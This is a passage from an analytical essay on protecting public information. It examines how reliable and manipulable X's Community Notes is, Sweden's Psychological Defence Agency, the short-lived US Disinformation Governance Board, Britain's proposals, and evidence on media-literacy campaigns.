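| Both approve, with independent errors | 36% | 4% | 90% |
| Both approve, but always judge alike | 60% | 20% | 75% |

If the two sides err independently, requiring both to agree makes the displayed notes more reliable but hides nearly two thirds of the accurate ones. If they make the same mistakes, the second side's approval doesn't make the notes more reliable, just as extra voters who copied one resident didn't improve the jury's verdict. The numbers are invented, but they fit the pattern on X, where displayed notes seem reliable and many false posts have no note.

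Community Notes works least well on the claims that divide people most, because an accurate note stays hidden if it angers one side. Readers may then take the missing note as a sign that the post is accurate. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that putting warnings on some false headlines made headlines without warnings seem more accurate.

Raters also divide over more than left-right politics. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and placed each rater and note on two viewpoint scales instead of one. The second scale seems to reflect trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news organisations, and it is largely independent of politics. Adding it improved predictions of ratings the researchers had held out, while a third scale added little. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left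 from right, X had shown 71.5% of those that were also neutral on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that divided raters most on it.

A note that links to a health agency can win over trusting people on both the left and the right and still fail because distrustful people on both sides reject it. X's single scale records the note as less helpful and doesn't show that the disagreement was about the agency. Andreou and Sirivianos accept that some of these notes may really be less helpful, and leave open whether X should show them. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work at X, reply that extra scales might pick up differences in taste, such as whether a rater likes jokes. The finding about trust still matters, because readers often need help most in disputes over whether an institution deserves belief.

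### Coordinated raters and tired ones

Followers of a popular account can band together to vote down a note. Columbia Journalism Review describes how Shadow of Ezra, an account that had posted a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy, asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote down the note correcting it. X had been displaying the note but withdrew it after about a day. The magazine's researchers found at least twenty more such appeals by that channel and one other. The timing suggests that the appeal worked, though other contributors may also have disliked the note.

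A better-organised group might fake agreement instead of opposing it. In simulations on past data, Selvam and colleagues found that a small coordinated group could sometimes make a weak note appear to have support from both sides. Before they published, X responded by adding a check that compares a note's overall score with its score among contributors X had asked to rate it. The simulations left out this and other safeguards, so they don't show how often such an attempt would succeed today. Large numbers of AI personas with different histories would be a harder test for the system than any of these cases.

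The system also depends on volunteers, who may give up. Zahra Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found in 2025 that people were far more likely to write another note if X displayed their first. Since X displays only one note in ten, many newcomers are probably discouraged. A small minority of raters already casts most of the ratings. AI may reduce some of the volunteers' work. R Street calculated that contributors supplied 304 ratings for every AI note that X displayed, compared with 908 for every human one. The Community Writer also deletes its own notes when early ratings suggest they will fail.

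AI could also drive human writers away. On 42% of the posts with a displayed note in June 2026, no person had proposed one. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that contributors saw a good AI note and felt no need to write their own. They may be right, but the figure could also mean that people had stopped bothering to write. Comparing human contributors' activity on subjects that the AI covers heavily with their activity on subjects it rarely covers would help to distinguish the two explanations.

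Small languages have too few volunteers. X displays 7.8% of Greek notes, compared with 10.9% of notes worldwide. Andreou and Sirivianos estimate that the Greek figure would be 11.7% if Greek notes received as many ratings as others. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, point out that no scoring rule can correct a post for which nobody has written a note.

### What notes owe to professional fact-checkers

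Community Notes improves on professional fact-checking in some ways. Notes are faster, and readers see them beside the claim. Morgan Wack and colleagues found that during the 2022 American midterms, the median fact-check came out four days after a false story first appeared.

But some contributors get their evidence from professional fact-checkers. Nadav Borenstein and colleagues found in 2025 that notes on already documented falsehoods were twice as likely as other notes to cite a fact-checking source. Zhao and Naaman found that crowds are quicker than professional fact-checkers but tend to build on the fact-checkers' work when a false story is common. Stewart and colleagues found only limited reliance on fact-checkers overall, which is compatible with these results because most notes deal with things a volunteer can look up, such as old photographs and misquoted statistics.

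Citations are an imperfect measure of how much notes depend on fact-checkers. They can understate it when a note links to a newspaper whose reporter learned the facts from a fact-checker. They can overstate it when a note's author linked to a fact-check for convenience, although the original document was just as easy to find. The hardest contributions to replace are probably those that take days of work, such as locating where someone filmed a video or getting a hospital to confirm its records. Volunteers and AI writers can link to the finished work for free, so its producers face the public-good problem of finding someone to fund it.

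Meta has already cut some of that funding. In January 2025 it announced that it would end its US programme of paying independent fact-checkers and adopt notes instead. In Meta's version, people must submit ten ratings before their ratings count, according to its *Community Notes*, and each note can have one source link, according to the Oversight Board's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025). If the fact-checkers close, notes on simple errors should continue much as before, but notes on elaborate falsehoods should take longer to appear or rely on worse sources. Researchers could test this in countries that lose a fact-checking organisation by comparing the sources contributors cite before and after it closes.

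In March 2026, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, considered whether the company should expand Community Notes to other countries. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* concluded that notes could improve online discussion if the system had enough scale, speed and protection against manipulation. It also warned of risks under repressive governments, in some elections and during crises. A contributor living under a repressive government might be in danger after correcting an official, and a note that takes a day to be agreed on is of little use during a riot.

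The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN, 2026) welcomed the Board's advice that Meta should keep working with independent fact-checkers, and wants notes to supplement their work. Its members have a financial interest in this, but the evidence on citations supports their position on complicated claims. Meta says on its *Community Notes PAO* page that it is partly implementing the Board's first recommendation, which covers the factors to weigh in choosing countries.

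### A public service that a company can switch off

People use Community Notes much as they use infrastructure. It deals with many kinds of content, from election rumours to doctored pictures, and other platforms have copied it. Jahangir (2026), in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*, describes Meta's system as similar to X's, and TikTok and YouTube have tried similar features. When a company ends another form of checking because it has notes, it makes its users depend on the notes.

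It is less like infrastructure in that one company controls it. X can raise the threshold, stop publishing the ratings or close the system, and contributors have no vote. The company also now writes about half of the displayed notes, and its owner, Elon Musk, is one of the people whose posts the notes are supposed to correct. None of the studies shows that Musk has interfered with a particular note. Outsiders could detect some kinds of interference by running the same code on the published ratings and checking whether a note that should have passed is missing.

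X offers this openness so that anyone can audit the system. Outsiders used the data to discover the second scale, and the Stanford collaboration found a weakness that X then repaired. X publishes its data voluntarily, though, and a later owner could stop. Laprevotte describes Meta's version as closed-source, so outsiders cannot examine it in the same way.

If X closed Community Notes, another organisation could copy the code in an afternoon, but replacing the contributors would be much harder. The program identifies people who usually disagree by comparing their past ratings of the same notes, and new volunteers would have no such ratings. A successor would also need permission to show readers its notes under posts on X.

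## Government bodies to protect public knowledge

A public body with a legal duty to protect the information the public relies on should be harder to shut down than Community Notes. Sweden has had such a body since 2022. The United States announced one that year, abandoned it within four months, and has since cut other federal work on foreign influence. Britain divides the work among several departments, and think tanks have repeatedly urged it to put someone in charge.

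| | Sweden | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Psychological Defence Agency | Disinformation Governance Board | Several departments, with the culture department leading since summer 2026 |
| Mandate | Identify, analyse and help to counter foreign influence | Guidelines for one department, according to its head; critics suspected more | "Information resilience" |
| Powers | Reports, advice, training, research grants | None over speech, according to the department | Platform regulation through Ofcom |
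| Budget | 172 million kronor in 2025 | not given | not given |
| Oversight | The government, with an advisory board | The Department of Homeland Security | Ministers and Parliament |
| Record | Four years of work, mostly self-assessed | Closed within four months | No single body to assess |

### Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency

Sweden first organised a psychological defence in the 1950s, to protect morale against Soviet propaganda, and let it shrink after the Cold War. Today's Psychological Defence Agency must identify and analyse misleading information that antagonistic foreign powers direct at Sweden, and help others counter it, according to its page *Our mission*. Its analysts call something malign influence only if a foreign actor is behind it and intends to do harm or to sway Swedes' perceptions, decisions and behaviour, so a rumour that a Swede starts in good faith doesn't count.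 None of the agency's listed tasks lets it remove posts or punish anyone for speaking.

*Årsredovisning 2025* (2026), the annual report of Myndigheten för psykologiskt försvar, puts the agency's costs for 2025 at 172.4 million kronor, or about 16 kronor per resident. The agency had 86 employees at the end of the year. Just over half the money went on operations, in which analysts follow public sources and report to the government. They wrote 37 reports, 14 of them about events that had set off unusual activity online, such as a school shooting in Örebro. About 20 times, they also helped other organisations respond to influence attempts. The rest paid for research, lectures, training and exercises, including a card game that teaches players how an influence campaign works.

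The agency rated its own results for 2025 as good. Its rules allow that rating when a result is at least as good as the previous year's. Most of the supporting figures count things the agency did, such as reports written and people taught, and don't measure whether anyone got better at telling true from false. A rise in the agency's output may also partly reflect a fall in the threat. In its annual report, the agency explained that analysts could write more partly because nobody had aimed a campaign at Sweden on the scale of those in 2022 and 2023, one of which accused Swedish social workers of kidnapping Muslim children.

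Shortly before the general election of 13 September 2026, the agency reported a network of about 1,200 fake accounts on X, some run by AI, which had produced more than 50,000 posts, comments and reposts. X then removed the network, according to Izvestia Ukraine. This is the most useful kind of work the agency does, because X could act on evidence that the accounts were fake without anyone judging the opinions they expressed.

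Karin Lönnheden, operational chief of Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, said the agency had seen no extensive coordinated activity around the 2026 election by the actors it follows, as B.T.'s *Svenske myndigheder* (2026) and Digi.no's *Ingen store angrep mot valget i Sverige* (2026) both report. B.T.'s headline, published the day after the vote, went further and said there were no signs of foreign influence. The agency could have missed smaller efforts, or efforts by actors it doesn't follow. The calm election also doesn't show that the agency deterred anyone, since it had judged beforehand that Sweden was not a priority target for Russia.

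Outsiders could estimate how many covert networks the agency misses by searching independently. Suppose the agency found 20 networks, a university team found 15, and 10 were on both lists. The agency would have found two thirds of the networks the university team found, which suggests that it finds about two thirds of all networks and that there are about 30 in total. Together the teams would have found 25, so both would have missed about five. The number missed would probably be higher, because the best-hidden networks are hard for everyone to find.

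In July 2026 the government published its first strategy for this work, Försvarsdepartementet's *Nationell strategi för psykologiskt försvar*, which gives the agency a much broader purpose. It makes strengthening the population's will to defend the country a core task of psychological defence. By 2030, the agency should be supporting the government with "overarching strategic messages" to that end. This goes beyond protecting how Swedes form their beliefs, because the government has already chosen the attitude it wants them to hold.

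One of those messages is that Sweden will never give up if another country attacks it, and that any report that resistance is to cease is false. This rule makes sense in wartime because an enemy can forge an order to surrender, and people who have decided in advance to disbelieve such orders can't be fooled by one. But it works by making them ignore evidence about whether resistance is to cease. In peacetime, Swedes need to weigh the evidence when they argue about how much to spend on defence or whom to conscript.

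### The board that lasted four months

In April 2022 Alejandro Mayorkas, the US secretary of homeland security, announced a Disinformation Governance Board within his department. The department had paused it by mid-May, and ExecutiveGov (2022) reported that its director, Nina Jankowicz, had resigned. According to Crime and Justice News' *Homeland Security Agency Cancels Disinformation Board*, conservatives, civil liberties advocates and some current and former officials had objected that the board could stifle free expression and that its mission was unclear.

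Mayorkas had told senators that the board was a working group to develop guidelines and "guardrails" that would protect civil liberties. The Republican senators Grassley and Hawley (2022) wrote to him that documents from whistleblowers showed it was meant to be much more. The department said that the board had nothing to do with policing speech and that critics had "grossly and intentionally mischaracterized" it, as quoted in Nextgov's *Advisory Subcommittee Says ‘No Need’ for Homeland Security’s Disinformation Board* (2022). That may be true of some critics, but the department had made the board easier to mischaracterize by announcing it without explaining its limits. Mark Jacobson, a disinformation expert quoted in the Free Speech Project's *Government disinformation board succumbs to disinformation*, said that staying silent lets people who spread disinformation "own the narrative".

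Mayorkas asked two former senior officials, Michael Chertoff and Jamie Gorelick, to lead a review. They concluded that there was no need for a board, and the department closed it on 24 August, HSToday reported. Chertoff told reporters that officials "don't have a red pencil to correct everything in the world that's not true" (The Washington Times, 2022), but he thought the department should counter falsehoods that interfere with its own work, such as a false evacuation route during a hurricane.

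Two weeks before the closure, the DHS Office of Inspector General had published *DHS Needs a Unified Strategy to Counter Disinformation Campaigns* (2022). The call for a strategy in its title is consistent with the review, because a department can have a strategy without a board. But closing the board left the coordination problem unsolved.

### Fewer warnings before the 2026 midterms

The second Trump administration went much further. In 2025 it closed the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and a State Department office that tracked foreign propaganda. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, justified closing the office by accusing it of helping to censor Americans. In the Swedish agency's annual report, its director general lists these closures among the year's setbacks, along with the United States' announcement that it would leave a European centre on hybrid threats in Helsinki.

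The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Trump set up in his first term, still exists. In 2024 it ran a war room on election day, shared intelligence with state and local officials, and updated reporters every few hours. Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the agency would be largely absent from the vote of 3 November 2026. Mannix (2026) reports in *Election Officials Fear Trump Has Compromised Cybersecurity Agency* that critics believe the administration has undermined the agency.

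*Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes CNN's finding that federal intelligence officers were still tracking Russian, Chinese and Iranian efforts, based on interviews with nearly a dozen election security experts. But cuts had left the channels for warning election officials at their weakest since 2016. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the same weakening in cooperation with states and technology companies. In terms of the four stages, the government was still producing information but had damaged its distribution. A county clerk who saw a fake notice about polling hours would have found it harder to learn whether other counties had the same one.

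These reports rely mostly on people who valued the old system, and none shows that a falsehood went uncorrected because there was no federal warning. To measure the effect, researchers could compare how long officials took to correct similar hoaxes in 2024 and 2026, and check whether states with their own monitoring teams were faster.

### Britain looks for someone to take charge

The scenario workshops identified government preparedness as one of seven areas for action. Demos had already made it one of five recommendations in February 2025. Demos wanted a new analysis of threats, clearer responsibility within government, stronger regulation, media policy that supports important news, and better protection for elections and candidates. In August 2026, it also called on the next government to confront "unaccountable corporate power" and Britain's dependence on foreign suppliers, and to revive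 local news.

The month before, Hannah Perry of Demos had made more detailed proposals in *New UK Prime Minister Should Elevate Defending Democracy Taskforce to Tackle Bots* (2026). She asked the prime minister to personally chair the taskforce, which dates from 2022. She also wanted the government to treat information crises as civil emergencies, and Ofcom to enforce crisis protocols for platforms rather than leave them voluntary.

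Perry credits Keir Starmer's government with investing in local news, promising the BBC a permanent charter, and planning to make trustworthy information more prominent online, though she thinks this was never enough. Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer in the summer of 2026. In his first week, he abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, one of seven departments that shared the work on "information resilience", and gave the culture department the lead. He did not create a new agency. RUSI's *Burnham’s Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, welcomes the change. The abolished department had been seeking investment from technology companies while also trying to reduce the harm on their platforms, and it often put investment first.

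In *Why the UK Now Needs a National Disinformation Agency*, published by RUSI in 2025, William Dixon argues for an agency modelled on the National Cyber Security Centre, a public-facing body that Britain decided to create in 2015. Until then, intelligence agencies had kept most of what they knew about state hackers secret. The centre began to share it with companies and the public so that they could defend themselves. Dixon wants the new agency to do the same with intelligence on influence operations, and to deal only with operations sponsored by foreign states.

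Sharing intelligence is the part of the model that transfers best, because it doesn't require anyone to own public debate the way a company owns its network. Dixon's examples are weaker. He says foreign states boosted the winner of the annulled first round of Romania's presidential election, but there is still no public proof of this. He also cites the Southport riots, but most of the rioters were local and British influencers did much of the inciting. An agency that dealt only with foreign states would have had little role in responding to those riots.

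These plans differ mainly in what they set out to protect.

| Proposal | What it protects | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| RUSI, 2025 | Elections and public opinion, from hostile states | An agency that detects operations and publishes what it knows |
| RUSI, 2026 | People's ability to find, assess and trust information | The culture department, with a separate unit for threats |
| Demos, 2025 and 2026 | The supply of information, including local news and the BBC | Regulation of platforms, media policy |
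| Perry, 2026 | Public communication in a crisis | A taskforce under the prime minister, binding crisis protocols |

Berk's *Designing for Resilience*, written for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, recommends that democracies build on their current focus on threats by working out what a healthy information system looks like. It also recommends that a public institution at arm's length from ministers coordinate this work. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Information Integrity* (2026) treats incentives as a separate layer, alongside the creation, consumption and distribution of information. That layer would include the money Channel3Now made from clicks and the job promotions that reward fake papers, both of which an agency looking for hostile states would miss.

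### The state as a judge of reliability

Officials who protect reliable ways of forming beliefs can't stay neutral on every question of fact, and taking sides is most dangerous when the question is about the state itself. In a dispute over whether the police mishandled a case or a minister hid a shortage, the state is a party and has a motive to treat its critics as the threat. This mistake is harder to correct when a government body makes it than when a newspaper does, because a newspaper's rivals can expose it, while the people best placed to expose the government body are the ones it has just called unreliable.

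Calling the matter "security" makes such mistakes harder to correct. Political scientists use the term "securitisation" for what happens when leaders present an issue as a threat to survival and so win acceptance for secrecy, haste and special powers that people would refuse in ordinary politics. The losing side in an argument over conscription can normally try again next year, but once officials describe its view as part of a foreign attack, its members have to prove their loyalty before anybody listens to their reasons. The foreword to the Swedish strategy cites a 1953 inquiry which held that the front line runs, figuratively, through every citizen's mind, a view that would imply that a Swede who changes her mind about defence spending has given ground to an enemy.

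Grassley and Hawley's suspicion of the American board is a right-wing version of this objection. Cory Doctorow's argument about captured regulators supports a left-wing one, because a company that can capture a drug regulator could also try to capture an agency that decides which health information is trustworthy. Governments also change hands, so a power that one party designs to protect the public from propaganda will eventually belong to its opponents.

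In *The Ethics of Cognitive Security* (2023), the philosopher Andrew Buzzell takes the objection seriously without concluding that governments should do nothing. Buzzell largely dismisses the complaint that such work treats citizens like children, and is more concerned that the distrust and division spread by hostile campaigns are often hard to distinguish from legitimate scepticism and ordinary disagreement. A state that tries to suppress the former may therefore suppress legitimate dissent as well. For this reason, Buzzell asks what cognitive security should aim to do, instead of assuming that security services already know.

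Buzzell's alternative borrows from environmental policy. An environmental agency needs some idea of what a healthy river is before it can identify pollution, and stopping the discharge upstream works better than filtering every glass of water. Buzzell would similarly have governments work out what a healthy information environment requires and address the causes of damage, even where this is more intrusive than removing individual posts. The approach does not depend on identifying an enemy, so it is less likely to turn critics into suspects. But somebody still has to judge what a healthy debate is. Buzzell expects any answer to be tentative and to need continuous public discussion, which would return the question to ordinary politics.

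The objection is strongest against a body that can label or suppress what people say. It is much weaker against one that maintains river gauges or trains reporters, and states have long run statistics offices, courts and schools without controlling every conclusion people reach with their help. Whether a government body is safe therefore depends largely on the limits on its powers. Refusing to act also has risks, because platforms and foreign agencies would go on shaping what people see.

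### How well the safeguards hold

The usual safeguard is to restrict the body to covert conduct by foreign states. This lets officials judge what an operator did, as with the fake accounts on X, without judging the opinions expressed. Sweden's definition requires a foreign actor and an intent to harm or influence, but the agency's duty to support government messages falls outside that limit. In Britain, pressure is growing to abandon the limit. RUSI's 2026 commentary cites an official review that found the division between domestic and foreign work "almost completely irrelevant", and the commentary's own definition of information threats includes material promoted by "political actors". Abandoning the limit would help with a case like Southport, but it would also let a government unit with investigative powers examine the opposition's campaign.

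Leaders can also misuse the label "foreign". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026) describes a televised address in July in which Trump alleged that China had sought to influence the 2020 election, but gave no evidence that anyone had disrupted a vote. By October, senior Democrats were preparing for the president to blame foreign interference for unwelcome midterm results, and wanted to be able to reach intelligence officials immediately if he did, according to News From The States' *Dems in Congress say they’re wary Trump won't accept results of election* (2026). Limiting a government body to foreign conduct protects against false claims that conduct was foreign only if someone independent can check those claims.

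Independence from ministers would help with that, but none of the three countries has much of it. According to the Psychological Defence Agency's *Organisation* page, its director general answers to the government and also chairs the advisory board that is supposed to ensure transparency. Members of parliament from three parties and a judge have sat on that board, so outsiders see some of the work, but the board's role is only advisory. The American board belonged to a cabinet department, and CISA's retreat shows that a president can weaken a body as easily as misuse it. Perry's plan would bring British efforts closer to the prime minister, which would speed up decisions during a riot but also leave a politician to decide when public anger counts as an information crisis.

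A government can avoid some of these difficulties by supporting information without judging its content. It can pay for local reporting by a fixed formula or fund tools for signing photographs. The Swedish agency pays a media institute to train journalists, and it hired an outside organiser for its media conferences so that participants could discuss the subject with somebody independent. British money for local news could work in a similar way if ministers didn't choose the newspapers. Making "trustworthy" news prominent on platforms is different, because somebody has to decide which news qualifies. The American board offered no such support, so its critics could judge it only on its supervisory role.

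Publication lets outsiders catch mistakes that the other safeguards miss. Sweden's agency sent its 37 reports to the government and most of them to partner agencies as well, but the public annual report gives their number and general subjects. The agency does publish research, including a study of leaked documents from a Russian influence firm. The British agency Dixon proposes would publish more, but it would have to release evidence as well as conclusions to avoid the problem Romania's intelligence notes created. Publishing the American board's mandate and limits on the first day would have shown whether some of its critics were right.

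Courts have more difficulty stopping a government body that gives advice than one that gives orders. If the Swedish agency wrongly told a ministry that a campaign group was repeating Russian messages, the group might never find out, and it would have no order to appeal against. A similar problem arose in the American case *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), in which two states and five individuals sued over federal officials' contacts with platforms about posts on COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not bring the case because they had not shown that the contacts were likely to cause them harm. In Britain, prosecutors who charge somebody with foreign interference have to prove a link to a foreign power. A parliamentary committee calls this high standard a loophole for hostile states, but it also protects citizens who merely share a hostile state's views.

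### When warnings make people doubt the truth

Even a well-designed public body can do harm by teaching people to spot falsehoods, its least controversial activity. In 2024, Emma Hoes and colleagues tested three common approaches: fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. In experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, all three made participants less likely to believe true statements as well as false ones.

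Whether such a campaign helps depends on how much of what people see is false. Suppose a campaign reduces the share of false stories that people believe from 40% to 20%, but also reduces the share of true stories they believe from 80% to 70%. The table shows how many of 100 stories they would judge correctly.

| Stories seen | Before the campaign | After the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 50 true, 50 false | 70 | 75 |
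| 95 true, 5 false | 79 | about 71 |

With these figures, the campaign produces more correct judgements only if more than a third of the stories are false. Experimenters often show participants equal numbers of true and false headlines, so a campaign can succeed in a test and fail among people who mostly read ordinary news. Counting errors treats them all as equally serious, but for someone about to send her savings to a fraudster, avoiding one more falsehood may be worth doubting many true stories.

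Later designs also try to raise belief in true stories. Sacha Altay and colleagues (2024) gave 3,919 Americans tips for recognising false news, tips for recognising reliable news, or a mixture. All three sets of tips made participants better at telling true stories from false ones. The tips on reliable news increased acceptance of true stories, the tips on false news reduced acceptance of false ones, and the mixture did both. The tips on reliable news also increased trust in traditional media.

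The Swedish strategy likewise calls for citizens to combine a critical attitude to sources with "a basic trust" in official information. The combination makes sense, but an agency that teaches trust in the government it serves has a conflict of interest. It could reduce that conflict by publishing the record that people should base their trust on. For example, a flood agency could state in each warning that flooding followed 34 of its last 40 warnings at that level. Residents would then have good reason to act on the next warning, or to ask what had gone wrong if the figure fell to 15.
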